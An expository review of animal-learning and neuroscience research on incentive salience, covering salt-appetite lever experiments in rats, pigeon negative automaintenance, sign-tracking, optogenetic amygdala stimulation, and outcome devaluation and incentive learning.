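Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, did this with a cue for something disgusting. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, Berridge's co-author on the theory itself.) The researchers ran a tube into the mouth of each of twelve rats. When a metal lever slid out of the wall, together with a sound such as a tone, a pulse of water three times as salty as the sea followed. Sugar water followed a different lever on the opposite wall, paired with a different sound. Nothing followed a third lever.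 The liquids arrived automatically, so the rats did not have to press anything.

They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least fifty pairings of each kind, the experimenters injected the rats one night with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the brain signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers alone, with no liquid. The rats had always found the salty water horrible, but the first time the salt lever came out, they went straight to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. One rat went to where the salt lever would come out before it appeared.

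The change was specific to salt. The rats found the sugar lever as attractive as before, and they continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier experience with the attractive sugar lever may have made it easier for a second lever to become attractive, though it had no such effect on the third.

The experimenters let the rats taste the salt again only afterwards. The rats now showed forty times as many liking reactions to it as on any earlier day, and less than half as many aversive ones. Tasting it did not make them any keener on the lever. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost most of its attraction, again before they had tasted the strong salt with normal sodium levels.

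Earlier experiments had found similar effects. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that, once short of sodium, drank a sour or bitter liquid because it had previously been mixed with salt. In another experiment, neurons in the ventral pallidum had not responded to a tone that signaled strong salt, but when the rats were short of sodium, they fired as vigorously to that tone as to one that signaled sugar. The lever experiment showed that the change is strong enough to make rats chew an object they had been avoiding.

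The salt experiment is evidence that wanting can change independently of learned value, but it does not separate wanting from liking, because both changed together. Over 80 per cent of the rats made liking reactions at the salt lever itself, towards the end of its presentations, before any salt had arrived. Evidence that wanting can change without liking has to come from experiments like Wyvell and Berridge's.

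### From a negative value to a positive one

Multiplication cannot produce this result, because no positive κ can make a negative value positive. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −1 and nothing of value follows it. If salt hunger raises κ to 5, the pull becomes 5 × −1 = −5, and the rat should flee from the lever faster than before. If κ falls to 0.1, the pull is −0.1, and the rat should be nearly indifferent to it.

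Allowing κ to be negative would reverse the sign of the values, but it would also reverse their ranking. If three strengths of salt water are worth −1, −2 and −3 to a normal rat, multiplying by −1 makes them worth 1, 2 and 3, so the worst becomes the best. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because when a whole family of tastes becomes better or worse, the favourite usually remains the favourite.

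They therefore use a second version for cases where good and bad change places. Instead of multiplying the reward by κ, it adds the logarithm of κ:

r̃ = r + log κ

When κ is 1, its natural logarithm is 0, so nothing changes. When κ is 5, its natural logarithm is about 1.6, so the pull of the salt lever becomes −1 + 1.6 = 0.6 and the rat should approach. Adding the same amount to the values for all three strengths of salt water raises them equally and keeps their order.

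This gets the sign right, but the model has two formulas, and the modeller chooses between them by checking whether the value changed sign. So the model can describe the salt result after the fact, which is less impressive than predicting it. Zhang and colleagues present the model as a step towards a better one.

The second weakness matters more. If salt hunger added 1.6 to the value of every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have gone from 0 to 1.6 and become more attractive than the salt lever, which did not happen. Zhang and colleagues say that each appetite has its own κ, which acts on the cues for its own rewards, and they list the details among the unsolved problems. But for salt hunger to act on the right lever, the brain must have recorded that this lever goes with salt. A stored value of −1 doesn't contain that information, since a lever paired with a mild shock might have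 the same value.

Psychologists call a learner *model-free* if it stores only a value for each cue, and *model-based* if it also stores what the cue leads to and works out a value when it needs one. A model-free rat would have to taste the salt again, find it good, and raise the lever's value over several trials. The rats in the experiment changed their response to the lever on the first trial, so they must have used some model of what the lever predicts.

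It was an unusual model, because model-based learners generally value an outcome according to their past experience of it, and the rats' past experience of the salt was all bad. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever brought back a memory of the salty taste itself, and that the sodium-deprived brain immediately gave this memory a new value. On this account, the rats did not need to reason that salt would now be good for them.

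Rats do not always revalue outcomes this quickly. When they have to choose an action from memory of what it used to bring, they often act as though nothing had changed until they have tasted the outcome in their new state. Robinson and Berridge think rapid revaluation depends on having a distinctive cue that can take on the new value.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan have described a model-based planner that might explain wanting equally well. It looks ahead through all the likely outcomes and can revalue one before the animal tastes it again. Zhang and colleagues raise two objections. First, in tests of transfer, the extra effort stops when the cue does, but a planner that had calculated that sugar was worth more effort should still have that estimate after the cue ends. Second, the cue itself becomes attractive. The rats in the salt experiment nibbled a metal lever with no salt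 on it. During training, the salt had reached their mouths without their doing anything, so chewing the lever made no sense as a plan for getting it.

Another approach puts bodily need into the definition of reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive to a standard learning model, which measures how far the body is from its proper balance. The same amount of salt can then be good for a rat that lacks sodium and bad for one that has enough. This is a less arbitrary explanation of the taste's change in value than choosing between two formulas. To explain why rats respond differently to the lever on the first trial, though, the model would still need to represent that the lever leads to salt.

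### Whether dopamine teaches or motivates

Many researchers who accept the prediction-error account think that dopamine contributes to motivation mainly by teaching. On this view, a cue is attractive because dopamine raised its stored value in the past. Samuel McClure, Daw and Read Montague proposed that incentive salience is this stored value. Roy Wise, who had given up the idea that dopamine is pleasure, took a similar position in 2012. He wrote that past reinforcement by a food or drug establishes the present craving for it.

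Amphetamine given at the time of the test increases cue-triggered pressing from the first presentation of the cue, before there has been any reward to learn from. If dopamine only drove learning, the drug should have no effect that early. The rats' attraction to the salt lever also counts against the idea that past reinforcement determines present attraction, because they had previously experienced only disgust.

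Some defenders of the teaching view propose that dopamine also sets the general vigour of behaviour, so that a rat with more dopamine does everything more energetically. This explains why amphetamine made Wyvell and Berridge's rats press the useless lever a little more when the light was off. It does not explain the much larger increase in pressing that occurred only during the sugar cue and only on the sugar lever.

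The salt experiment is weaker evidence about dopamine than about wanting. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The lever and salt hunger together produced large increases in Fos in the accumbens and in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons are. But Fos shows only that neurons in these regions were active, and the experimenters did not block dopamine to see whether the lever lost its attraction. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not affect salt appetite, although shutting down the accumbens as a whole reduced the motivation for salt. This does not refute Robinson and Berridge, because an appetite for salt and the pull of a cue for salt might depend on different chemistry. The best evidence for dopamine as a motivator therefore comes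 from the experiments with amphetamine and dopamine blockers.

Berridge and Robinson's 1998 conclusion that rats do not need dopamine to learn new likes and dislikes is also incomplete. Steinberg and colleagues' blocking experiment is strong evidence that dopamine can drive learning, even if some learning happens without it. The incentive-salience theory has always included a similar role for dopamine. To explain why rats on dopamine blockers slow down only gradually, Berridge and Terry Robinson suggested that each pairing of cue and reward "reboosts" the cue's attraction, and that the blockers prevent this. Zhang and colleagues accept that the prediction error is a reasonable description of reboosting. The disagreement is over whether dopamine also acts when the animal meets the cue again, and the transfer experiments indicate that it does.

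In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking backwards from important events, rather than by learning what to expect after a cue, as the prediction-error account holds. When something important happens, the animal searches its memory for whatever reliably came before, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth finding. In one of their experiments, they gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to the drops grew with experience, which is hard to explain if it simply measures surprise.

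Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues defended the older account in 2025. They taught mice that a cue predicted a reward, then gave extra rewards at other times, which made the cue less informative. The mice licked less in anticipation after the cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. Neither change occurred when a second cue signalled the extra rewards. The backward-looking model could not explain this difference, but a temporal-difference model could, provided it treated the wait between trials as a situation with its own value. The result favours prediction errors in that experiment, but the predictions depend heavily on which situations the modeller assumes the animal can distinguish. Both accounts are about learning, so either could be right and dopamine could still make cues attractive as well.

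Brain imaging in people has not settled whether reward signals in the striatum reflect wanting or prediction. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* compared pictures of food that volunteers knew would lead to a taste of juice with similar pictures that led to nothing. The accumbens responded to the pictures that predicted juice, and more strongly than to erotic pictures or pictures of mutilated bodies. But a thirsty or hungry volunteer would also want to see a picture that predicts juice. To separate wanting from prediction, an experimenter would have to change how much people want the juice without changing what the picture predicts.

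### Whether a desire is a prediction of value

In *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*, Berridge (2023) argues that desire and the expectation of gain are different psychological processes with different brain mechanisms. This challenges a more general form of the teaching view, in which some theorists define desire as the expectation of gain because the two follow each other so closely. Berridge argues that a creature can even desire something it remembers as bad and predicts will be bad.

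Zhang and colleagues had made a similar point using terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Remembered utility* is how good a person recalls an outcome being, *predicted utility* is how good they expect it to be, *experienced utility* is how good it turns out to be, and *decision utility* is how strongly they pursue it. A sensible chooser lets decision utility follow predicted utility. On Berridge's theory, incentive salience can raise decision utility far above the other three, which Zhang and colleagues call irrational wanting.

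The salt experiment clearly separates desire from *remembered* value, because the rats had no good memories of the salt. Whether it also separates desire from *predicted* value depends on what counts as the rat's prediction. If the prediction is the negative value stored for the lever, the rats went after something they predicted would be bad. But the lever also reminded them of the taste of salt, and if their brains now gave that taste a positive value, they could equally be described as predicting, correctly, that the salt would be good. Someone who defines desire as expected gain can therefore accept the results and say that the rats' expectations changed overnight.

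The amphetamine experiment is harder to redescribe in this way. The drug did not make sugar more enjoyable, so a rat that expected more enjoyment would have been wrong, and only during the thirty-second periods when the light was on. The rats had learned that the light brought free pellets, which gave them no reason to expect pressing to be more rewarding while it was on. A defender could still propose that amphetamine raises the rats' expectation whenever the cue is present. Their behaviour doesn't rule this out, because pressing is the only sign of what they expected. People can say what they expect from something before they reach for it, so a person who predicts that a drug will be disappointing but still feels drawn to it is a better test of Berridge's claim than a rat is.

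## Cues that animals pursue at the cost of the reward

An animal cannot report what it expects from a cue, but an experimenter can arrange for it to lose food whenever it approaches the cue. If the animal still approaches, the food it earns can't explain why. Animal trainers saw behaviour like this before psychologists designed experiments to produce it.

### Pigs that would not bank their coins

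Keller and Marian Breland used methods from the psychology laboratory to train animals for fairs, shop displays and television commercials. After training more than 6,000 animals of thirty-eight species, they described a series of similar failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961).

A pig had to pick up large wooden coins and carry them to a piggy bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for one portion of food. At first it did this quickly and neatly. Over the following weeks it began to drop each coin on the way, root at it, toss it in the air and root at it again. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat. The Brelands suspected that the pig wasn't hungry enough, but making it hungrier made the rooting worse. The same thing happened with pig after pig.

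A raccoon had to drop coins into a metal box to get food. It managed this with one coin, though it had trouble letting go. With two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, and the rubbing increased even though it never brought any food. Chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide, but about a fifth of them dragged the capsules into the cage instead and pounded them on the floor.

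The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*, because the animals drifted from what they had learned towards their species' natural ways of getting food. Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash it, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. Rooting a coin along the ground is harder work than carrying it, so saving effort cannot explain the drift.

Instinct explains what the pig does to the wooden coin, but not why it treats a piece of wood that way. The pig had probably learned to treat the coin as if it were food because the coin had regularly come before food. Another of the Brelands' cases fits this explanation. Chickens learned to pull a loop that swung a toy bat, and they got food when the ball hit the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage that had kept the chickens away from the ball, the birds chased it all over the field, although chasing it had never earned them food.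 Still, these are trainers' reports, and the Brelands did not compare the coins with similar objects that had never led to food.

### Pigeons that peck away their grain

*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, on the wall of a pigeon's box and then delivered grain whatever the bird did. Sixty-eight of seventy pigeons pecked the lit key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Birds that received the grain before the light, or the two at unrelated times, did not reliably peck.

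Grain could not have caused the first peck by rewarding it, but it often arrived just after a peck, so it might have rewarded later ones by accident. Williams and Williams removed this possibility in 1969. On each trial they lit the key for six seconds and then gave the pigeon grain only if it had not pecked, so the bird could get all the grain by never pecking.

All ten pigeons that started on this procedure began to peck the key, and nine of them kept it up. Other birds had first earned grain by pecking. When Williams and Williams switched them to the new rule, they pecked slightly less but continued for over 1,000 trials. Psychologists call this *negative automaintenance*. (The design came from work on salivation. A dog named Vicki went on salivating through 800 trials in which salivating lost her the food.)

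The prediction-error rule explains why the pecking does not die out. Let a portion of grain be worth 1. The value of the light then settles at the share of trials on which grain follows, which is the share on which the bird doesn't peck. Suppose the bird's chance of pecking is 0.8 times the light's value. If V is that value, then:

V = 1 − 0.8V, so V = 5/9

The bird pecks on 0.8 × 5/9 = 4/9 of the trials and loses the grain each time. If it pecks less for a while, grain follows the light more often, the light's value rises, and the bird pecks more again.

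Watching a monkey earn juice could not show whether it was pursuing the juice or the reward signal, but a pigeon that pecks loses both. When the pigeon holds back, the grain produces an error of 1 − 5/9 = 4/9. When it pecks, the missing grain produces an error of 0 − 5/9 = −5/9. Each peck therefore reduces both the grain and the reward signal by 1, so pecking maximizes neither. This assumes that grain is the only source of reward in the experiment. If pecking a bright disc itself produced some reward signal, the bird might be giving up grain for that signal, and the procedure could not rule this out.

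The pigeons do notice when pecking loses them grain. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared two keys in the same birds. Pecking the red key cancelled the grain, while pecking the white key had no effect on it. The birds behaved differently towards the two keys, but they still pecked the red one.

Schwartz and Williams (1972) suggest a reason in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*. They timed each peck and found that a pigeon's first pecks at a key were short. What the pecks earned or lost affected the number of long pecks but not the number of short ones. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks belong to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that food increases them directly. On this account, short pecks are more like the dog's salivation than like a choice.

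### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

In a later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues, pigeons pecked less persistently than those of Williams and Williams. The procedure was slightly different, in that the key stayed lit after a peck. This may explain the weaker pecking, but so may differences between individual birds, since such differences are large in rats.

In the usual experiment with rats, a lever slides out of the wall for a few seconds and food then drops into a dish, whatever the rat does. Some rats go to the lever and sniff, nibble and bite it, which is called *sign-tracking*. Others go to the dish and wait, which is *goal-tracking*, and a third group alternates. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, report that sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn equally well that the lever predicts food. Sign-trackers keep approaching the lever for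 longer after the food has stopped coming.

Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, applied this difference to the disagreement over pigeons. Their simulated pigeon has both a model-based system, which plans, and a model-free one, which stores a value for each object. The bird adds the two together, with a weight w that sets how much the stored values count:

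score of an action = w × (value of the object it is aimed at) + (1 − w) × (advantage according to the plan)

Suppose the light has a stored value of 0.5. Holding back is the best plan, so its advantage is 0, and it isn't aimed at any object, so its score is also 0. Both birds know that pecking loses one portion of grain, so its advantage is −1 for each of them. With w at 0.9, pecking scores 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and the bird usually pecks. The bird with w at 0.2 usually holds back, because pecking scores only 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7.

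Lesaint and colleagues reproduced both sets of results by simulating Williams and Williams's pigeons as sign-trackers and Sanabria's as goal-trackers. Their model also reproduced Williams and Williams's finding that pigeons unable to stop pecking would switch to a second lit key where pecking did no harm. But they set the weights by hand and aimed only to match the general pattern, so the model is only a possible explanation of the disagreement. Heck and colleagues describe a 2026 modelling study by Degni and colleagues, which found that sign-trackers were slower to update the values of cues, not that they gave those values more weight.

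In 2011 Flagel and colleagues found that trained sign-trackers released a burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens when the lever appeared. Goal-trackers released little or none at that moment, and their dopamine kept responding to the food throughout training. Blocking dopamine receptors stopped rats from learning to sign-track but did not impair goal-tracking.

Heck and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that dopamine carries only a prediction error. If it did, the burst should have moved to the lever in every rat that had learned that the lever predicted food. Others think dopamine does carry a prediction error, but only for the system that stores the values of objects. On their account, sign-trackers rely mainly on this system, while goal-trackers learn from a model of which events follow which. Both accounts allow a rat to know that food is coming without finding the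 lever attractive.

Goal-trackers may also be attracted to a cue, since the dish is itself a cue for food. In *Which Cue to "Want?"*, Mahler and Berridge (2009) stimulated opioid receptors in the central amygdala, which strengthened each rat's attraction to the cue it already preferred.

Researchers have looked for the same two types in people. In one task, a pattern appears at the top of a screen, and then a picture of a coin appears somewhere else. An eye tracker records whether the person looks longer at the pattern or at the place where the coin will appear. In another task, people search a display for a target, and the experimenters measure how much an item that signals a large payment slows their search.

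Both tasks are doubtful measures of what the rats do. The search task has no equivalent of waiting at the dish, so a person whom the item does not slow down counts as more of a goal-tracker by default. People also look more at cues whose outcome is uncertain, possibly because they are trying to find out what the cue means, so someone who stares at the pattern might be curious about it without wanting it. A slightly slower search is also a small loss compared with a pig missing its dinner.

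Uncertainty affects animals too. Rats respond more strongly to a cue that only sometimes precedes food than to one that always does. When a pigeon loses its grain on some trials by pecking the light, the light becomes an unreliable cue, which may be another reason the pigeon keeps pecking.

### Steering the pull with a laser

A learned object can attract pigeons and pigs at the expense of food, but nobody chose which object would do so. In experiments on the central amygdala, researchers could choose the object by using *optogenetics*, in which a virus gives neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a laser can make them fire.

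In *Optogenetic Excitation of Central Amygdala Amplifies and Narrows Incentive Motivation*, Robinson, Warlow and Berridge (2014) let rats earn sucrose in two equally good ways and paired only one of them with a laser that excited the central amygdala. The rats pursued the sucrose that came with the laser and largely ignored the other, although they would not work for the laser alone.

The last result matters most because it distinguishes between two explanations of the laser's effect. Suppose each portion of sucrose is worth 1. If the laser felt good or supplied a reward signal worth 2, the paired sucrose would be worth 1 + 2 = 3 and the laser alone would be worth 2, so the rats should have worked for the laser alone. If the laser instead multiplied the attraction of whatever it accompanied by 3, the paired sucrose would be worth 3 × 1 = 3 and the laser alone 3 × 0 = 0. The rats did not work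 for the laser alone, as the second calculation predicts.

Experiments with cocaine gave similar results, with some exceptions. Warlow, Robinson and Berridge (2017), in *Optogenetic Central Amygdala Stimulation Intensifies and Narrows Motivation for Cocaine*, again found that the laser had no value to the rats by itself. In *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems*, the laser stimulated one type of neuron in the amygdala or the accumbens. Rats came to prefer cocaine paired with the laser by 4 to 1 over an equal dose without it, but most of them also worked a little for the laser alone. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption*, amygdala stimulation shifted rats' choices between alcohol and sugar solutions, but the size of the shift depended partly on which drinks they already preferred.

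*Optogenetic Central Amygdala Stimulation is Highly Reinforcing and Strongly Outcompetes Fentanyl Self-Administration* (Chaloux-Pinette, Mirelez-Prince and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest contrary result, which held in male rats but not in females. Warlow and colleagues used female rats in the cocaine experiment, so sex may explain part of the disagreement.

### Drawn to a rod that gives shocks

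Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, first gave rats a choice between sucrose and an injection of cocaine, one of which was paired with a laser. By the fourth day, rats chose the laser-paired option 87 per cent of the time, while control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, chose the two about equally often.

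Warlow and colleagues then paired the laser with a metal rod that was wrapped in electrified wire and stuck out of the wall of a box. The laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod, and touching the rod gave the rat a shock. Control rats touched it once or twice and then kept away, and most of them kicked bedding at it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats kept returning to the rod, taking an average of five shocks in the first twenty-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third, and about two-thirds of them chewed it.

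When the experimenters put a large block in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it about five times each to reach the rod. Rats also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod, and did so over 300 per cent more often than to hear a sound from their home cage.

The rats flinched at each shock, so the shocks probably still hurt. The laser does not seem to make rats fearless. When Warlow and colleagues paired it with a tone that signalled an unavoidable foot shock, the rats froze more at the tone. The rats also didn't seem to want the pain. They sniffed closely at the rod and sometimes held a paw back before touching it, which suggests that the rod attracted them despite the shocks.

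Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found a stronger effect. Stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session and controls fewer than 2, even though the experimenters stopped any session that reached 20. Stimulating only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor worked as well as stimulating all types together. Stimulating the type that had made rats prefer one dose of cocaine to another did not draw them to the rod.

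Liking for the laser may add to the rod's attraction, but it cannot be the main reason that rats put up with the shocks if they would not work for the laser at all. In the 2020 experiment, only 7 of 29 rats worked for the laser alone, and among the rats tested with the rod, those that did took no more shocks than the others. In 2025, about 60 per cent worked for it, some more than a thousand times a session. Those that worked for it took about 17 shocks a session, and those that would not took about 14. The difference was not significant, but with fewer than twenty rats in each comparison, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

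Nguyen and Berridge also argue that the shocks themselves made the rod more attractive, because a dummy rod that brought the laser without any shock did not attract stimulated rats more than controls. But their touch counts could also mean that the laser merely stopped the rats from avoiding a painful object. Stimulated rats touched the dummy 18 to 20 times, more often than they touched the electrified rod. Controls touched it about 26 times, since it was harmless and they were free to explore it. The climbing and chewing are better evidence of attraction, and in 2020 no rat chewed the dummy.

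Multiplication explains the sucrose result, but not the salt lever or the rod. It would only make the rats avoid the rod more, whereas the laser made them attracted to it. The laser did increase fear in the case of the tone and the foot shock. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the laser amplifies any event that already matters to the rat, good or bad, and that whether this produces attraction or fear depends on the situation. For instance, the rat could avoid the rod but not the foot shock. This explanation fits all the results, but it does not predict whether a new case will produce attraction or fear.

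It also leaves open the possibility that the rats were seeking a reward signal. If the laser and the shock together trigger more dopamine release than either does alone, a rat could seek that combined signal at the rod and still ignore the laser elsewhere. The experimenters found more active neurons in the ventral tegmental area of rats drawn to the rod than in controls, but they did not compare the electrified rod with the dummy. Recording dopamine release at both rods would test this possibility.

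### Mistakes or values

The pecking pigeon is a counterexample to the claim that behaviour always maximizes the reward signal, unless pecking supplies a signal of its own. A critic can accept this and still deny that the pigeon values the key. A man who blinks when something flies at his face doesn't value blinking, and he may blink even if offered money not to. On this view the pigeon values the grain, and a reflex-like system makes it peck at anything that predicts grain, as it makes dogs salivate. This works against the pigeon when an experimenter penalizes pecking.

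The short pecks support the critic because their consequences did not affect them. So does the way the Brelands' animals handled their tokens, which resembled how their species handle food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) allowed for such cases in a general theory of learning. They argued that reinforcement, like natural selection, can only eliminate what some other process has produced. If food keeps prompting a pigeon to peck, the loss of grain may never eliminate the pecking.

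The rats at the shock rod are harder to explain this way. Climbing over a block is not part of how a rat eats, and the rats had to learn to poke a hole to hear a sound. An animal that finds new ways to reach an object is doing more than reacting to it. But the evidence from the sound is mixed. Nguyen and Berridge's rats poked more on the day when they could produce the sound by poking, but they poked the hole that produced it no more than the one that did nothing. The sound may therefore only have excited them.

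The attraction also depended on the laser. When Warlow and colleagues switched it off, seven of eight rats cut their visits to the rod by more than half, and some began to kick bedding at it. In the later experiment, shocks fell to about a fifth or less of their earlier level, then rose again when the laser came back on. So the rats had learned that the rod hurt, and they avoided it once the laser stopped amplifying its attraction. A critic could call the attraction a temporary disturbance of what the rats value.

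The best evidence that animals will pursue a costly object by flexible means therefore comes from rats that had laser light delivered into their brains. Animals with unaltered brains mostly pecked, rooted and rubbed. If a pigeon learned a new, roundabout way to reach the lit key and kept using it despite losing the grain each time, its behavior would be much harder to explain as a set of reflexes.

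## Goals: how animals learn what an outcome is worth to them

The pigeons kept pecking a lit key even though pecking lost them grain. Rats that press levers are often more flexible, and psychologists test this flexibility in two ways. They check whether the rat responds to what its action causes. If food starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses, it should stop pressing. They also check whether the rat responds to what the outcome is worth to it now. If the food has become disgusting, the rat should stop working for it. Psychologists call an action that passes both tests *goal-directed*.

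A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers directly. *Neural Correlates of Emotion Regulation in the Ventral Prefrontal Cortex* describes habits as links between a stimulus and a response, formed by long repetition. A woman who moved house last month and drives to her old address after work is acting from habit. She knows where she lives and doesn't want to be at the old place.

Researchers learn more about what an animal values from the test of present worth, because an animal can pass it only if it has some record of which outcome its action produces.

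### Spoiling the food

In *outcome devaluation*, an experimenter makes a rewarding object unattractive and checks whether the behaviour aimed at it falls at once. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type without requiring a press. They then used illness to put some rats off the food they had worked for and the others off the free food. When the rats were returned to the lever, which now produced no food, those put off the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

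Sickness alone might make a rat sluggish, but both groups had been sick and had an aversion to a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Adams and Dickinson left out the food during the critical test because a rat that got it might learn from the test itself that pressing brings something nasty. Without the food, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brought this food and that this food was now bad.

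A model-free learner stores only a value for pressing. That value would not change while the learner was away from the lever, so it would go on pressing even if the food had lost its worth in the meantime. Adams found in 1982 that rats with a lot of practice do this. Some researchers explain drug use as the same kind of habit.

### Learning by tasting

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson later found that making a rat ill is often not enough. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the experiments. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then received a sickening injection of lithium chloride. Some of them got to taste the sugar water again before the test. Only these rats pressed less. The others pressed as if nothing had happened, although the sugar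 water would have disgusted them had they got any. (Adams and Dickinson's rats had gone through several pairings of food and illness, so they had met the food again after it first made them sick.)

Dickinson tells a story about doing this himself, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes retells in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine that evening and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt nothing wrong until he saw the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

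Balleine showed in 1992 that hunger works in much the same way. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes how Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let one group eat its fill. When the lever gave no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing brought food again, the full rats gave up after a few trials. Conversely, rats that had learned to press while well fed pressed slowly when hungry, unless they had eaten that food while hungry before. Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*. An animal has to consume something in a given state to learn what it is worth to the animal in that state.

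Dickinson and Balleine saw an advantage in incentive learning, though it seems strange that a hungry rat would need it to want food. They write, in a passage quoted in the lecture *An Interface Problem*, that incentive learning frees goal-directed actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation". Hunger affects these actions only through what the rat has learned about food, rather than directly.

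### Actions close to the food

Robert Rescorla got a different result. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with illness a single time. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, even though they had not tasted the food since the illness.

Balleine and colleagues noticed something similar in their own data. Their rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Flap-pushing changed at once, but pressing changed only after the rats had tasted the food again. Until then, a full rat would press the lever but not open the flap. Rescorla's apparatus had no flap, so pressing was the last thing the rat did before reaching the food.

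To test whether an action's closeness to the food made the difference, they taught sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and half did the reverse. After one session with sugar water, they gave eight rats lithium chloride immediately to make them sick. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the sickness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar water available, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats that had been made sick immediately performed the second much less often than the others.

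Another sixteen rats were all made sick immediately. Before the test, half tasted the sugar water again and half got plain water. Tasting it again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. When the sugar water came back, both actions declined, so the first action was not simply immune to the change.

Balleine and colleagues suggest that two processes are involved. The sight of whatever the rat handles just before it drinks becomes a Pavlovian cue, and illness directly weakens that cue's pull. The earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting. Experiments that damaged rats' brains support this division. Destroying the shell of the nucleus accumbens removed the effect of Pavlovian cues on lever-pressing but left the effect of devaluation, and destroying the core did the opposite. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian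 incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, also report that the two processes depend on dopamine in different ways. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped a cue from making rats approach the food or work harder.

A single process might still explain the results. Perhaps the last action reminds the rat of the sugar water's most striking features, such as its taste, while the first action reminds it only of vaguer ones. If illness makes the striking features unpleasant first, the vaguer ones might become unpleasant only when the rat experiences all the features together again.

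### Whether the goal is the food or the pleasure

*Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) credits Dickinson and Balleine with the idea that pleasure serves as "an interface between sensation and goal-directed action". For example, a hungry rat finds food especially pleasant when it eats, so it learns to value that food highly when hungry. The next time it is hungry, it thinks of the food, recalls its high value and presses the lever. On this account, the rat's goal is still the food, and pleasure determines how much the rat values it.

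This has the same structure as de Font-Reaulx's comparison with sight, in which a signal from the retina informs an estimate about a tree. It also explains why rats go on working for sugar water that can no longer please them.

But a rat that cared only about pleasure would do the same. It would treat sugar water as a means to pleasure, and it couldn't know that the means had stopped working until it tasted the sugar water again. Dickinson might have looked for watermelon because he wanted watermelon, or because he wanted pleasure and wrongly expected watermelon to provide it. Incentive learning shows how an outcome gets its value, but not whether the animal wants that outcome for its own sake. It also doesn't show that the rat has to *feel* the pleasure, since a liking reaction that the rat was not aware of could update the value just as well.

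The salt experiment is a more direct challenge. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever when they were short of sodium, although they had never tasted strong salt in that state. If a need could affect behaviour only once the animal had tasted the thing while needing it, the rats should have stayed away.

Byrnes thinks timing explains the contradiction. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas the rats in the incentive learning experiments had to press, walk over to the food and open the flap. He proposes that the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One is a general prediction of how good a plan is, which comes from past experience and can reach back over many steps. Specific bodily predictions, such as that salt is about to touch the tongue, fade within seconds. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond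 to these specific predictions according to what the body needs, so a sudden need for salt can change the appeal of a salt cue but not of an action several steps before the salt.

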